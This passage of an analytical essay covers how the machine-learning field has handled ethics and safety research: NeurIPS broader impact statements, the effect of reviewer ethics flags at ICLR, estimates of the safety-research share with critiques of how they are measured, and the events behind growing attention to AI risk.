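In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact", covering positive and negative outcomes. Computer scientists led by Brent Hecht had proposed something similar in 2018. The consequences of writing a bad statement were unclear. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) noted that the organisers promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement, but also said they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

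Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating that the requirement did not apply. The organisers had allowed this for very theoretical work, and 25% of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

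Ashurst and colleagues also found that authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Statements contained synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude because both words have technical meanings in machine learning, as in "false positive". Nanayakkara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more reliably by reading 300 statements. Some authors listed only benefits, and others wrote that the consequences would depend on how people used the method, which is true of nearly any method. A few did the exercise properly, including a team that worked through what its method could mean for parole decisions. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. Respondents saw it as a "burden".

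The requirement clearly made authors write about impact, but it is unclear whether it changed how they thought about their research. The AI Index claimed in 2021 that it had led to a "deeper integration" of ethics into technical work, but this went beyond the evidence. Authors had usually finished their experiments before they wrote the impact statement.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist includes a question on whether the paper discussed potential negative effects on society. Other conferences adopted milder versions. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) reports that CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss such effects.

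Conferences also began to let reviewers flag papers for ethical problems. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether flags changed the research. They used ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, because it publishes reviews even for rejected papers. They found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared publicly in a new version. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, and 153 had mainly changes in wording. Only 76 (17%) had different methods or procedures, such as removing information that identified people or adding a safety test.

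The 17% figure may overstate the flags' effect, since there was no comparison group and some of these papers might have changed anyway. It could also be too low, because the researchers couldn't trace projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag. An unchanged paper isn't necessarily an ethical failure, since in most of the 25 cases the researchers studied closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may sometimes have been wrong.

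The number of flagged papers at ICLR rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Most of this increase came from the growth of the conference, as submissions rose nearly sixfold while the flagged share rose from about 3% to a little under 6%.

### Shares since 2019

The broadest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. *Still a drop in the bucket* added data for 2023 and found that safety research grew especially sharply that year but remained a very small share of AI research.

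ETO defines AI safety research broadly, including work on fairness and gender bias as well as attacks on AI systems. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that such definitions are controversial among safety researchers. A computer program decides which articles qualify. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that analysts trained it on labels from simple rules, such as whether certain keywords appeared, and kept only rules that were right at least 74% of the time on a test set. If the true share of safety research is around 2%, a program that wrongly accepted 1% of the other articles would be wrong about roughly a third of the articles it labelled as safety research.

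The change was much larger at the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts the safety papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2019 to 2026, using a language model that read the title and abstract of every accepted paper. The annual number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold. Their share grew less, though still more than 25-fold, because the conferences also grew.

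| What analysts counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics terms in titles at leading AI and robotics conferences | Up to 2018 | At most 1.2 per 100 titles |
| People working full time on AI safety | 2016 | About 1% of AI scientists |
| Safety articles, widely defined, in all AI research | 2017–2022 | About 2% |
| Safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2019 | 0.3% |
| Safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2026 | 8.3% |

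The starting figure of 0.3% is suspiciously low. The three conferences accepted about 2,700 papers in 2019, so 0.3% is only about eight papers. Attacks that fool neural networks were already a popular subject, and the count treats defences against them as safety research, so a person reading the 2019 programmes would probably find many more. A language model in 2026 may identify safety work mainly by today's vocabulary. The true rise is probably less than 25-fold, but even if the 2019 share had been 2%, it would have quadrupled in seven years.

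The count leaves out nearly all of the 2010s, but since 2019 safety research has grown much faster than the field as a whole. The largest topic among the safety papers was interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a network, followed by training models to behave as intended. These are technical subjects, so their growth shows little about how many people do the social research that Crawford and Calo asked for, such as studying how software affects patients or defendants.

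### What drove the attention

A natural explanation is that machine learning improved and people then began to worry. Some of the dates fit this badly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2009 | AI's share of New York Times articles starts to rise steeply |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| December 2013 | DeepMind's first Atari results |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
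| December 2014 | First workshop on fairness in machine learning |
| January 2015 | Open letter on beneficial AI and Musk's gift |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | ProPublica publishes *Machine Bias* |
| February 2018 | First fairness and AI-ethics conferences |
| March 2018 | Uber crash and Cambridge Analytica reports |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

AlexNet cannot have caused a rise in press coverage that began three years earlier. Fast and Horvitz called the cause "unclear" but mentioned two possible causes, which were a revival of neural networks in speech and language research and the front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. The story can hardly explain the rise fully, since it was itself an example of press interest.

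*Superintelligence*, the open letter and Musk's donation all came after AlexNet but before AlphaGo's victory. Bostrom was developing an argument that Good and Omohundro had made before deep learning had any famous successes, so AlexNet and the Atari program may have brought him more readers without giving him the idea. The fairness workshops began well over a year before ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, so scandals don't explain the start of fairness research either, though the story gave the field its best-known example and a data set that hundreds of researchers used.

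Concern about AI could lead to technical progress as well as result from it. Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 partly because they feared what powerful AI might do in the wrong hands, and OpenAI went on to build GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

Statistics can't rescue the comparison. An analyst might try to explain attention $A$ in each year $t$ by technical progress $T$, scandals $S$ and money $M$:

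$$A_t = \alpha + \beta_T T_t + \beta_S S_t + \beta_M M_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The regression estimates four coefficients from only eight yearly observations, from 2012 to 2019, and all the series rise together, so almost any causal explanation would fit the data. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in technical progress that the other two series predict. The variance of the estimate of $\beta_T$ is then $1/(1-R^2)$ times what it would be if the series were unrelated. With an $R^2$ of 0.95, which is quite plausible for series that all climb steadily, the variance is 20 times as large and the margin of error about 4.5 times as wide.

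Causes are easiest to find when a change is sudden, and the share of safety papers at the three big conferences rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024. Since a paper often takes about a year from idea to publication, the release of ChatGPT is an obvious candidate. But so is the statement on extinction that the heads of the leading laboratories signed six months later, in May 2023, and new grants for safety research arrived at around the same time.

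An analyst could compare papers on language with papers on robotics, because ChatGPT transformed language research much more than robotics. If safety work increased more among the language papers, that would suggest that the technology caused the increase. It would not show whether researchers had become more worried, though, because language models also made safety research much easier. A student with a laptop and a small budget could now test a powerful model for dangerous behaviour, which would have been nearly impossible in 2016.
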